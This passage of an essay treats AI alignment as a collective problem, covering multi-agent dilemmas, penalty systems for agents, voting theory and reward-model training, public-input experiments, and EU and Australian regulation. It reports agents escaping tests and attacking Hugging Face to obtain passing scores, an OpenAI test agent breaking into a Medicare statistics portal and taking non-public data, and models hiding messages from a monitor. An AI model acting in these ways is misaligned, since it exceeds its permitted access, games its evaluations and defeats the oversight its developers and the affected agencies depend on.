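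*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues more cautiously that even perfectly aligned personal AI representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems. It leaves the question open, saying the answer depends on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states were in an arms race, AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might rush to make binding threats before their rivals could. Cleverer farm agents would likewise be quicker to propose a pact, but also better at hiding how much water they pumped. The larger models that Bajaj and colleagues tested were worse than the smaller ones at correcting one another, though the test involved credit decisions, which are very different from arms control.

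### Whether a group is just a larger system

Someone who holds the system-property view can answer that a group of AI systems is itself a system, so engineers should test and train the group if it misbehaves.

This works fairly well for the AI consultancy. One developer supplies the model, one client gives the orders, and the constitution defines what is acceptable, so engineers can test a team much as they would a single agent. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 suggests that better models can sometimes make better teams.

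The farms are harder because Christiano's definition refers to an operator, and ten pumps have ten operators. Before engineers can align the group, somebody has to decide what the owners collectively want. This is easy while the farms are identical, since they all prefer 0 to −2. But suppose one farm grows vegetables and could earn 8 from an extra unit of water. Letting it pump would raise the group's total by 3 and cost each of the other nine farms 0.5. Better engineering wouldn't settle whether those nine should accept the loss. In Critch's economy, nobody even has the authority to test and retrain the whole system.

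Großmann argues that the problem of establishing alignment returns at every level. If alignment is what makes a model safe to release, it must still hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If groups need a separate kind of alignment, the guarantee for individual models does not extend to groups. An aligned group then has to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives, so someone has to establish alignment again.

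One of Großmann's examples is paperwork. Filing hundreds of comments or applications with a public office used to take so much time that few people did it. An AI assistant that helps its user object to a new road does nothing wrong. But if everyone has such an assistant, the planning office may receive more objections than its staff can read. Testing the assistants as a group wouldn't reveal the problem unless the test included the office.

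But having to check again at each level doesn't make the task hopeless. Aircraft makers test bolts, then wings, then whole aircraft, and air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart. Flying is very safe, even though good bolts alone don't guarantee a safe flight. Großmann's argument shows that testing a model can't establish that a society using it will be aligned, but not that alignment must fail at the higher levels. The worry is greatest where nobody coordinates the systems as air traffic controllers coordinate aircraft. Some people expect existing institutions to do this, because they see AI as a "normal technology" whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. Großmann agrees that institutions matter, but warns that they also change in response to AI, which can create new risks.

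Whether good behaviour by each agent adds up to a good collective outcome also depends on the rule the agents follow. On the farms, agents that each serve their owner produce a bad outcome together. But if none of the ten agents pumps more than its share, the group can't pump more than the ten shares combined. Developers can therefore get good results from a group by choosing each agent's rules with the whole group in mind. However, an agent that keeps to its share leaves its owner 2.5 worse off, and the owner may replace it with one that pumps more unless something holds all ten farms to the same rule.

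### Fines for software

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes surrounding the agents with software that penalises violations. The approach comes from mechanism design, the part of economics concerned with choosing rules so that people who pursue their own interests produce a good result. The penalty has to exceed the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule. On the farms, that gain is 2.5, so a fine of 2.6 leaves a farm that takes extra water 0.1 worse off, whatever the others do. All ten agents then take no extra water, and each is still doing the best it can for its owner. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to be more than 5.

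In the proposal, a public document called the manifest sets out the rules in machine-readable form. One rule might be that if an agent exceeds its quota, its farm pays 2.6. A program called the Oracle compares the agents' recorded actions and messages with the manifest, and another called the Controller imposes penalties. A "governance graph" lists the standings an agent can have, such as fined or suspended, and the events that move it from one to another. For example, a second violation within a month might lead to suspension. Because the system relies only on what agents visibly do, the same rules can cover agents from different developers, and an auditor can inspect the rules without access to the models.

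This changes what all ten farm owners gain at the same time, which retraining a single agent can't do. But Pierucci and colleagues go too far when they say that it makes good behaviour rational whatever an agent's internal preferences. A fine deters an agent only if losing money would set back its goals or it serves an owner who cares about the money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and a fine might not have deterred them at all. Suspension would work better, provided the agent couldn't get around it. The Oracle can also miss things, and the paper cites evidence that language models can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text.

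The system would also enforce a bad manifest just as it would a good one. The paper is mainly theoretical, though a companion paper applies the idea to stopping pricing agents from colluding. Sellers could instead write a manifest that fined any agent for cutting its prices, and the Oracle and the Controller would then enforce their cartel. The ten farms could likewise agree on quotas that suited all of them but dried up a stream their neighbours used.

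## Can the wishes of many stakeholders be combined?

The farms' neighbours would want a say in the water quotas. People who fish in the stream might want one too, and perhaps someone should represent the interests of the fish. Anyone combining these wishes must first decide whose to include.

### Who counts

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman made "stakeholder" a standard term in business ethics with a 1984 book. He used it for anyone who can affect, or is affected by, a company's pursuit of its goals. In his theory, managers should take account of employees, suppliers, customers and neighbours as well as shareholders, but the managers still decide. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has examined a more demanding principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A hospital could follow Freeman's theory by thinking carefully about its patients'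 relatives, but the principle Goodin examined would require the hospital to ask them.

This principle is hard to apply because we can't tell whom a decision affects until we know what the decision is. Suppose a hospital is choosing what its medical assistant should do. If the assistant only reminds patients to take their tablets, it affects few other people. If it also screens for inherited disease, it affects the patients' siblings and children, who may learn things about themselves that they didn't want to know. The relatives should therefore vote if the hospital is going to choose screening, but nobody knows whether it will until after the vote. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect. He accepts that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. It would also give power to whoever draws up the options, who could deny the relatives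 a vote by leaving out screening.

Both theories can include non-users such as the relatives, because neither requires people to use a product before they count. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, also count everyone an AI system affects, which can mean the whole public. They expect that some stakeholders' preferences should weigh more than others', and suggest that a council advised by experts could set the weights democratically. Somebody would still have to choose the council, and the paper leaves open exactly who the stakeholders are.

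Future people are harder to include because the hospital can consider them but can't consult them, and because some decisions change who will exist. Eckersley (2019) points out in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a system for allocating doctors' time and laboratory tests has to trade off people's length of life, quality of life and fertility. He draws on a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no ranking of possible populations can respect all of our strong intuitions about them.

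A simple version starts with 1,000 people whose welfare is 100 each. Raising each of them to 101 and adding a million people whose lives, at 1, are just worth living doesn't seem to make things worse. Giving all 1,001,000 people a welfare of 2 then raises the total and removes the inequality, so this seems at least as good. But the result is a huge population with lives barely worth living, and most people would say the original 1,000 very happy people were the better outcome. These judgements form a cycle. Giving future people a proxy vote wouldn't help, because even a single planner who knew everyone's welfare would face the same cycle.

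*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals. A child may grow up and complain that the representative got it wrong, but a laboratory mouse never will, so its representative has to rely on a theory of what is good for mice. The representative is then judging the mouse's interests, which is different from combining wishes.

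A developer can't ask everyone, even among adults who can speak for themselves. Conitzer and colleagues mention several substitutes, including a representative sample, a citizens' assembly, and elected delegates. Developers have mostly recruited raters through crowdwork sites and contractors instead.

### A vote with no winner

Suppose the hospital has settled who may vote, and the remaining question is what the assistant should do when it notices something in a patient's test results. The choices are:

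- A: tell the patient about every finding
- B: tell the patient about serious findings only
- C: send all findings to the doctor, who tells the patient

The voters fall into three equal groups. Young patients without a regular doctor want the assistant to tell them as much as possible, so they rank the policies A, B, C. Anxious patients want few alarms, so they rank them B, C, A. Patients with long-term illnesses want full information, preferably from someone who can explain it, and dislike partial information most, so they rank the policies C, A, B.

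| Contest | Young patients | Anxious patients | Long-term patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Although each group's own ranking is consistent, two-thirds of the voters would prefer a particular alternative to whichever policy the hospital adopts.

The hospital could hold two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy. If it starts with A against B, A wins but then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with C against A, the final winner is B. An administrator who knew the rankings could therefore make any of the three policies win by choosing the order of the votes.

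Unequal groups don't remove the problem. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, which fits the hospital's three policies:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three reasonable voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives a policy two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff drops the policy with the fewest first places, which is C. Four of C's six voters then move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the policies two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

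### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no cleverer way of counting rankings could avoid such difficulties altogether. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for the group, and set these conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings the voters may have.
- The group's ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
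- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always shares one particular voter's preferences.

Majority voting on each pair breaks the second condition, because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it breaks the last condition. Suppose two of the 23 voters switch their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C. C drops to 23 points, so B now wins with 24. The group's ranking of B and C has reversed, even though no voter changed their mind about which of the two is better.

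Those two voters may not have changed their minds about A either. They wanted B to win, and putting C last was a way to make that happen. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this kind of dishonesty, as Conitzer and colleagues summarise the result.

Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every conceivable set of rankings, which is a demanding requirement. Groups can still choose sensibly in some cases. If one policy beats each of the others head to head, as often happens, majority voting has a clear winner. The theorem also does not show that all rules are equally bad. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to relax the independence condition and let the choice between two options depend partly on what voters think of other options. That leaves many usable rules, with different faults.

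The theorem also covers only rankings, which don't record how much people care. Eckersley thinks it may not apply to AI systems, because it results from two constraints they may escape: we can't compare different people's preferences, and voters need a reason to be honest. (The concern about honesty actually comes from Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result.) An assistant that had talked to every patient for years might well know who would lie awake over a harmless shadow on a scan. But it would still need a common scale to compare one patient's dread with another's irritation, and the designer would have to choose that scale.

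People also exaggerate when it helps them get the result they want. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer out of ten. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. The average would be 5, but by giving it 0 the third rater can bring the average down to 4, closer to his own view. Using the median (the middle rating) prevents this, since the median is 6 either way. But it would also be 6 if the third rater sincerely thought the answer deserved 0, so the rule that is safest against exaggeration also ignores some real differences in how strongly people feel.

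Another response to a cycle is to refuse to rank the options. Eckersley proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions treat such conflicts as uncertainty about which option is better. He proves that in a cycle of three options, at least two of the three comparisons have to be uncertain. If the hospital doubts only that C is better than A, then A over B and B over C still imply that A is better than C. An uncertain system might ask a person, do nothing, or choose at random, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

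A maximal lottery is a more careful version of random choice. It sets the odds so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat it on average in a majority vote. With three equal groups, each policy gets a one-in-three chance. With the 23 voters, B gets 7 chances in 11, A gets 3, and C gets 1. This seems reasonable for a chatbot that millions of people ask about a controversial topic, since different users can get different answers. Patients would be less happy if a hospital used a lottery to decide whether to tell them about a tumour.

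### How training already combines preferences

A developer who trains a model on many people's ratings is using a rule of this kind, whether or not anybody chose it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, work out which rule it is. In the standard method, a reward model gives each answer x a score r(x), and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring x to y is

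1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

The method treats disagreement as noise around a single correct score. If it had unlimited data and could score each answer freely, it would rank each answer by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. This ranking is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century.

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to a question about vitamins. The short reply recommends a capsule, and the longer one adds that the capsule contains pork gelatine. Seventy raters slightly prefer the short reply. The other 30 avoid pork for religious or ethical reasons and strongly object to the omission. If each of the 70 gains 1 from the short reply and each of the 30 loses 10, the short reply leaves the group worse off by 300 − 70 = 230. The reward model learns only that 70 per cent of raters preferred the short reply,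 which would also be true if the 30 barely cared.

The next stage of training can make this worse. A setting, β, controls how hard the developer pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the short reply by (7/3)^β. If the two replies were equally likely at the start, the model gives the short reply 70 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 98.6 per cent of the time when β is 5. When β is 5, a preference that 30 per cent of raters hold strongly has almost no effect on what users see.

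Training doesn't always favour the majority, though. Suppose the split is 60 to 40, and the developer adds a paraphrase of the longer reply that everyone finds slightly clumsier than the original. The 60 now rank the replies short, long, paraphrase, and the 40 rank them long, paraphrase, short. By the Borda count, the short reply gets 120 points and the long one 140, so the minority's favourite wins because the developer added a near-copy of it. This is a realistic worry because language models produce paraphrases constantly. Researchers have proposed giving near-copies less weight, but then somebody has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

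The same result might seem desirable if the third reply were a real alternative rather than a paraphrase, because nobody ranks the long reply last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate, and that critics find the winners bland. Whether a group gets the answer it prefers therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer generated for comparison.

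In practice the reward model can't score each answer independently, because the same adjustable numbers determine all its scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank answer A below answer B even when every rater prefers A. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

Some of these faults have remedies. With one comparison per rater, developers can't tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between people with strong views. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater can give them enough information to apply whatever welfare rule they choose. How long a rater hesitates may also indicate how much she cares. Developers could also separately survey the people who avoid pork, and require that the assistant never omit the ingredient.

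But each of these remedies involves a further choice. Like Großmann on fair processes, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral decisions somewhere else, often out of sight. They discuss a program that has to decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Its designers could follow public opinion instead of weighing the girl's dignity against the historical record themselves, but they would still have to decide whose opinion to ask for, how to measure it, and how to count it. If most of the public had never heard of the war, a simple count might favor removing the picture, while a count that gave historians more weight might favor keeping it.

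### Other places to ask people

Asking people to rate finished answers means consulting them late. Bachmann and colleagues identify earlier opportunities, starting with the decision whether to build the system at all. People could then help choose the training data, the labels, the type of model, the aims of training, the values the system should follow, and the standard it must meet before release. Once the system is running, they could influence which sources it consults.

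Different decisions suit different rules for combining preferences. For the medical assistant, stakeholders might each name the highest rate of missed diagnoses they would accept, and the hospital could adopt the median, which one extreme demand would not shift much. Choosing a short list of values for a constitution is more like electing a committee, and proportional rules can keep a majority from choosing every value on the list.

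Bachmann and colleagues also turn conditions from voting theory into tests of a finished system. To test whether taking part can backfire, for example, an auditor could run the assistant with and without one group's stated preferences and count how often the group does worse when they are included. Equal treatment is too weak a test by itself, since a system that ignored all its stakeholders would pass. A better test for minorities covers many decisions together. A group with 30 per cent of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 30 per cent of the decisions, even if it would lose a majority vote on each one. Bachmann and colleagues have not tried these tests on a real system, and doing so would require a reliable way to tell which of two outputs a group prefers.

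### Experiments with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a language model in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted statements on a website and voted on one another's. The software picked out statements with support across groups that otherwise disagreed, which gives minorities some protection against being outvoted by a simple majority. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution.

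Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, consider this an improvement on a constitution that a company writes alone, but they find many of the statements too vague to guide a model. Participants agreed, for instance, that "The AI should be fun" and that it "should always do the right thing". They also agreed that it should not give advice, a rule that would not suit a medical assistant. Two people who vote for the same sentence may interpret it differently, so participants may agree less than their votes suggest.

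Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried a more detailed method with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They chose three divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering her, and summarised the reply on a card. One card was about whether the assistant could help her find people with more life experience to talk to. Participants then compared cards and said which value was wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network they call a moral graph.

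Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them as experts. These results are encouraging on a question that usually divides people, but a language model helped write the cards and may have phrased everyone's values in the same agreeable way. Klingefjord and colleagues also did not train a model, so the experiment did not test whether one built from the graph would satisfy the same people.

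OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

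On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some participants may have been much less satisfied than others, since the average would be the same if nine-tenths of them agreed 85 per cent of the time and the rest only 35 per cent. OpenAI warns that the model doing the ranking had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

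Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. The company says that proposals to change rules higher in its chain of command are less likely to succeed, especially if those rules are OpenAI's own, at the top. It didn't check the final wording with the participants. The public thus had some influence on the Model Spec, more than most companies' customers get, but couldn't insist on any change.

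There may be good reasons for some of the refusals. Participants judged one conversation at a time, while OpenAI's reviewers had to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a huge scale. A participant who liked a persuasive leaflet might not have wanted the model to write ten million of them. But a citizens' assembly could also consider effects at that scale if it had the time and evidence.

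The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator that helps a group deliberate and find a common position. Halpern and colleagues cite it as an example of using AI to help people decide things together, whereas the other projects use people's opinions to shape AI. At the hospital, such a mediator might detect that the three groups want different things for themselves and suggest a policy D, under which each patient says in advance how much she wants to know. All three groups might prefer D to the policies that put them in a cycle. A counting rule would not have found D, because it only selects from the options it is given. The relatives would still need someone in the discussion to bring up inherited disease.

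### Whether the theorems matter

One could take this as a reason to give up on aligning AI with society's wishes. If different fair voting rules produce different winners from the same ballots, "what society wants" may have no definite meaning, and a developer who claims to follow it is really following a rule it chose.

The same theorems apply to democracies. No country has an electoral system that meets all of Arrow's conditions, yet few people conclude that elections are pointless. Citizens accept a flawed rule partly because they knew it beforehand, it gives nobody permanent control, and they can vote again. Constitutions also protect some interests from majorities altogether. A hospital could do the same by publishing its counting rule before the vote, guaranteeing every patient access to her own results whatever the others prefer, and holding another vote in two years.

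This reply has some force, but it depends on features that much of AI training lacks. Few people who rate answers know that training resembles a Borda count, and someone who dislikes a model's answer can't find out whether a majority, a paraphrase or the developer's instructions produced it. Elections are also vulnerable to fraud, but they have scrutineers. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that a wealthy outsider could bribe a developer's raters. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that someone might manipulate society's values themselves to bias the AI systems built to follow them.

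AI developers can give different people different models, an option governments mostly lack. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a party of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up. Separate models would work well for how bluntly an assistant talks to its own user, and OpenAI already offers custom personalities. They wouldn't settle whether an assistant should warn a patient's sister about an inherited disease, because the patient and the sister can't both get their way. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate systems with different goals may conflict.

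The theorems therefore mean that developers cannot claim a neutral calculation discovers what everybody wants and leaves nobody responsible for the answer, but developers can still make a defensible choice. OpenAI could state which rule it uses to combine ratings, report how often each group's preferences lose, and give reasons for rejecting a popular amendment. The people who keep losing could then argue for another rule, but they would also need someone with the power to check OpenAI's figures and make the company reply.

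## Can institutions do what the governance view asks of them?

In August 2026, the European Union gained some of that power over OpenAI and its competitors. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now demand information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the Commission can fine those that break the rules. The governance view needs institutions with at least four powers, which a regulator of loan assistants would need too:

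- to set limits on aims, for example by capping the interest an assistant may charge
- to inspect a system and find out whether it keeps to those limits
- to represent the people whom the system affects, including those who never use it
- to stop or correct a system that does harm

### Who had these powers in late 2026

Developers still chose most of their models' aims, through behaviour specifications and training, but governments had set some limits. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that an EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images began to apply on 2 December. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The ban rules out only these uses of AI, so it does not help the bank's borrowers.

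The Commission also has powers of inspection. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office started by asking questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and describes the AI Office's approach before then as very cooperative. (His own firm represents AI developers.)

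On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says that the companies reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacks an overall picture and learned of some cases from the press. She adds that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

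The EU's AI Act may not cover these incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and legal experts doubt that it applies here. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the Act doesn't apply during a test but does once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. A court may have to decide who is right.

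The corresponding arrangements at the White House were voluntary. The Associated Press reported in September that Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported the same month that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI had promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see much more than a regulator who sends it questions, but the company could ask them to leave. State governments have their own powers, and Virkkunen said several were already investigating.

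The people affected by AI had the least power. The AI Office offers one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Under the ban on fake intimate images, individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court without having to persuade a regulator to act. But people usually complain after the harm has occurred, and a complaint gives them no say in what AI systems should do in general. The developers' public-input experiments came closer to giving people a say, though participants couldn't insist on any change.

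The Commission has considerable power on paper to stop a system, since it can keep a model off the European market. But Hardwareluxx reported in mid-October that the Commission had not found any breach or imposed any sanction over the escaped agents. Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible. Keeping a model off the market would also do little about models that nobody sells, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. To prevent that attack, a regulator would have needed the power to stop a test inside the company.

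### The Medicare breach

Australia had to deal with a similar incident without a dedicated AI regulator. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the agent's actions from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, read parts of some internal files, and took data that was not public.

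| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
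| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator | 144 |

Some early reports gave other dates. In KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), Albanese says the agent got in on 18 July, but the documents released later support June.

The breach did little damage. The portal held health spending totals, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the information was not very sensitive and had since been made public. He compared the information to something behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed without being asked. By Christiano's definition, the breach was a failure of alignment, since OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

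The government was angrier about the delay. OpenAI had sent its email four weeks after its discovery, to an address where members of the public can report security problems. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" during that time. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

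A legal deadline for reporting would have helped, but most of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach. If OpenAI discovered it on 12 August and the law had required it to notify the government within three days, the email would have arrived by 15 August, on day 57 instead of day 83. OpenAI found the breach only by going back over what it described as billions of test and training runs. To shorten the time before discovery, the law would have to make companies watch their agents more closely. Australia caused some of the remaining delay, because the news took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. Its security agencies had not detected the intrusion either.

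Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to safer systems, which inconvenienced researchers who used the portal. OpenAI has paid no reported penalty. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would consider criminal charges, but the federal police later told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

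In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors could bring a case without proving that anyone at the company intended the harm.

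These were still plans, and the legislation was not due until 2027. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only that the government should "consider" compulsory reporting. The government also kept the review secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The public learned about the nine days inside government because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the documents.

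### Captured regulators and token consultation

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. AI companies have money and expertise that regulators lack, and they learn the facts first. *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they supported compulsory incident reporting. A cynic might say they support it because it will burden them little, especially as companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the independent testing and how anyone would know the testers were competent. Many people who could do the testing probably work for AI companies or hope to.

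But a company may support a good rule, and leniency towards those who report can make sense, because a regulator that punished every report would receive fewer of them. It matters more whether outsiders can act if the regulator becomes too friendly with the industry. Under the EU's ban on intimate images, they can go to court themselves, and in Australia a senator from outside the government obtained documents that embarrassed both the government and OpenAI. Spreading powers among courts, parliaments and regulators makes it harder for the industry to capture oversight, but all of them need evidence, much of which is on the companies' computers.

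Another complaint is that institutions consult people without giving them any power. Mona Sloane and colleagues argued against relying on such exercises in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and Abeba Birhane and colleagues asked who benefits from them in *Power to the People?* The bank could hold ten meetings with borrowers and leave its prices unchanged. The meetings might even help the bank, since it could tell critics that it had listened.

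Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, describes "ceremonies of consultation without voice" in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) and suggests conditions for avoiding them. The participants should be representative, the proceedings should be public, and the institution should have to adopt each proposal or justify its refusal. The bank could meet these conditions and still refuse every proposal, but it would have to publish its reasons, and a borrower could take them to a regulator or a newspaper. People with a strong claim, such as those who pay £500 for a loan that costs their neighbours £200, would probably still need a right that they could enforce even if the bank disagreed.

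### Slow regulators and competing states

European regulators have a mixed record with large technology companies. The European Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, a separate law covering online platforms. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports that since April 2023 the Commission had opened more than a dozen proceedings under the Digital Services Act and reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation, but had fined only three companies. Some cases had been running for years. Software threats can develop much faster than that. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found software weakness, and that with AI they need about ten hours.

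The Commission replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that its purpose is to improve online services, not to collect fines. It had just closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, agreed among other things to make it easier to report illegal content. Counting fines would leave out this result. Regulators also don't have to work as fast as hackers. A building inspector who requires sprinklers doesn't need to arrive before the fire spreads. Similarly, a law could require developers to install automatic monitoring before they start a dangerous test. The monitoring would have to work in minutes, even if the regulator took months. But somebody has to write the requirement in time, and the Medicare breach happened before Australia had such a requirement.

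Competition between states is a more serious difficulty. A government may fear that slowing its own AI companies would only help its rivals' companies, and smaller countries may worry about losing access to the best models. Marles said AI "is not a technology we can run away from". Like the ten farms, governments may therefore fail to act even if they would all prefer common rules.

Large markets can partly overcome this. A developer in California that wants European customers has to follow European rules, even if its own government's are looser, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to train separate models. This works only for models the developer wants to sell in Europe. The EU has much less influence over research in other countries, and the tests that led to the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches were research. Regulating such tests requires the developer's home country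 to take part, or states to agree on common rules. Altman and other heads of AI companies asked the United Nations for regulation in September, in the same week that Australia disclosed the Medicare breach, but their speeches created no legal obligations.

### When the censor holds the powers

A government that acquires these powers may also use them badly. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

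A developer can steer a model at several stages. Before training, engineers can filter the data, which makes it harder for the model to repeat the facts they removed. After this initial training, they can train it further on examples chosen to favour one ideology. Once the model is in use, hidden instructions can change its answers within minutes, and a separate filter can block an answer that the model has already begun to give. Filtering the data has the deepest effect but takes enormous resources and access to the whole training process, while hidden instructions take few resources and have only a superficial effect.

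Most of their evidence comes from China. Since August 2023, rules from its internet regulator have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer. About half of these prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese model give an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Some Western models also give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because they were trained on text that had already passed through Chinese censorship.

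Private owners can do something similar. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because someone had edited its hidden instructions. After one edit added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler.

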